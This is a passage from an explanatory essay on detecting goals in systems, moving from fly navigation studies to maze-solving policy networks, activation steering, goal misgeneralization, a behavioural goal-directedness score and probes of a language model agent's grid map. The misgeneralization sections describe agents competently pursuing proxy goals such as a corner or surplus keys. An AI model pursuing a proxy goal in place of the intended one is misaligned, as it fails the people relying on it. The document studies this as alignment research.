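The researchers also moved the corridor 20 millimetres farther away each time a fly left it. The usual return path then fell short of the edge, but the flies kept walking until they found it, which rules out a return of fixed length. In tilted corridors, the flies returned at different angles, so they were not simply using one angle relative to the wind.

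When the researchers removed a tilted corridor, the flies kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to it, even hundreds of millimetres past its old position. Their target was therefore a direction rather than a place. Tests with only stationary corridors could not have shown this, because walking in that direction would also have taken the flies back to the corridor.

### Retargeting networks without memory

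Researchers have redirected artificial agents in a similar way. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that earlier researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five area. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

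A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that marked the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The 11 per cent is a control for disruption unrelated to the cheese's location.

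Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. With one channel edited, the agent followed the direct path to the chosen square with an average probability of 0.647 per step. Editing all 11 channels raised this to 0.695. At those probabilities, the agent would complete a ten-step path 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of the time, respectively. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also locate the cheese in other ways.

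Editing these channels may have the same effect as making the agent see cheese where there is none. The agent then heads for a different place, but its tendency to seek cheese remains in the weights. The marked location is a target variable for where the agent goes, but not for what it seeks.

A 2026 follow-up used Heist, a game in which the agent normally collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, before reaching a gem. The same channels responded to all four items, but at different levels of activity. In a test maze with one item in each of four arms and no locks, the agent took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made it take the green key 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 led it to the red key 52 per cent of the time.

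This is only partly like turning a thermostat's dial, because nobody could predict which offset would select which item. In another layer, the red key needed a small positive offset instead of a large negative one. The large offsets also pushed the network outside its normal range of activity. Retargeting is stronger evidence when the experimenter can predict the new endpoint before making the change, as with the two sites in the fly.

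Setting activity to zero in parts of the grid gave clearer results. The agent avoided those arms of the maze whichever item they contained, although nothing blocked them. The edit therefore seems to change which places attract the agent, not which item it seeks.

Both networks are feedforward. Their convolutional layers compute each move from the current picture and keep no state for the next move. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports that a closely related maze agent has no recurrent elements. These networks cannot have recurrent attractors of their own, yet experimenters can redirect them by changing an internal variable. The only feedback loop runs through the maze, because each move changes the next picture. If the experimenter stops changing the variable, the next move depends on the actual picture again.

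### Targets that coincide in training

Successful retargeting does not settle what the target is. The maze agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations. In one version, the cheese was always exactly in the corner during training, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward. Only moving the cheese showed that the agent had learned to go to the corner.

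Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

The choice of test level therefore matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent with the intended goal and an agent with a proxy goal should behave differently in it. Most levels with ten keys and three chests separate the two goals, but most with three keys and ten chests barely do, so testing on thousands of new levels of the latter kind would still not reveal which goal the agent had learned.

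An agent's route can also suggest a preference it doesn't have. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent may step on one object only because it lies on the way to another. The study therefore used mazes with the dead ends removed, so that an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other.

### A network with nothing to reach

The comparison in step five is the least developed part of the procedure. Siciliano and colleagues came close to making it when they recorded the smells a fly encountered while tracking a corridor, then replayed them regardless of how the fly moved. The timing of the smells was the same, but the fly no longer had an edge to find. Its preferred direction faded within a few encounters, so the smells alone could not maintain it.

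Artificial networks would allow a closer comparison. One network could receive a flash at some angle and, after a delay, have to turn to face it. A second could receive the same flash and a recording of the first network's changing headings, but only have to report the flash's angle and the first network's final heading. Both would need to store the flash's angle and the first network's heading, so both might develop two ring attractors with similar eigenvalues.

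To tell the networks apart, the experimenter would shift the remembered angle by 30 degrees in each. In the steering network, this should change how the network steers until the heading reaches the new target. In the reporting network, it should change only the reported number. Pushing the headings would also distinguish them, because only the steering network could correct the disturbance.

### Scoring behaviour alone

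*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness as how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it seeks a given outcome than by assuming it acts at random. This measure does not require looking inside the system.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The model predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese with probability

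p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where a larger β means a more reliable cheese-seeker. The score uses whichever β gives the best predictions. If the mouse reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best p is 0.8, and the score is

0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the measure treats seeking and avoiding alike.

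MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The score fell as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four, even though the agent still acted optimally. Reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of a goal, because many kinds of behaviour would do so.

Behavioural scores and searches for fixed points fail in different cases, as examples from earlier sections illustrate:

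| System | Search for fixed points | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| Memory filter | Finds a line attractor | Zero for any outcome outside the network |
| Feedforward maze agent | Has no recurrent state to search | Can measure how well "cheese" or "corner" predicts its moves |
| Beer's circle-catching agent | Finds no attractor in the agent and object together | High for ending up beneath circles |
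| Compass needle | Finds an attractor | High for pointing north |
| Network with an attractor it has not yet reached | Can find it if the search starts nearby | Cannot detect it until it affects behaviour |

The memory filter scores zero because it cannot affect the outcome being scored. MacDermott and colleagues prove that no such system can score above zero. The score therefore distinguishes the memory filter from a thermostat, even though the two have identical equations. But step two is still needed to distinguish a compass needle from an agent. A needle pushed left or right at random always turns back towards north and scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse.

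The score also depends on where the researcher tests the system. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for seeking cheese if the cheese is always on the right. If the cheese is equally often on either side, the same mouse scores zero for seeking cheese but still 0.69 for going right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that understanding a network's internal mechanism might give more reliable results in new situations. The outcome being tested matters too, because any system whose choices aren't random can score perfectly for "wanting" to take exactly the actions it takes.

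### Comparing actions with an agent's own map

An agent may also fail because it misunderstands its surroundings rather than because it lacks a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

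The model made more mistakes in larger and denser grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right. Irrelevant objects did affect it. When the researchers added a key but no door, the model collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. A behavioural score that measured only the intended goal would count these moves as errors without showing that they were towards the key.

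Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. A nonlinear probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids, it identified 76 per cent correctly, while a linear probe identified 39 per cent. The reconstructed maps showed roughly where the model and the goal were but often got the walls wrong.

On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been correct if its reconstructed map had been the real one. This suggests that many failures came from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. But some wrong moves would also be correct on a randomly altered map, so the figure needs to be compared with results from such maps. Overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed one, so the real grid explained them slightly better. Allowing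 several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the 82.5 per cent figure, but it also made it easier for any move to count as correct.

Other probes were used to predict the model's planned moves. Just before the model acted, a probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the model had written out its reasoning, accuracy was 42 per cent, but plans of five or more moves were slightly easier to read at that stage. Fixed-point analysis would miss all of this in an ordinary transformer. The probes, however, cannot show whether a plan would persist after a disturbance.

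The probes also leave step two unfinished. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions where they had decoded the map, didn't change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. The first is close to giving the model a different grid, and the second may only insert a different answer. Neither result identifies a separate variable that sets the model's destination.
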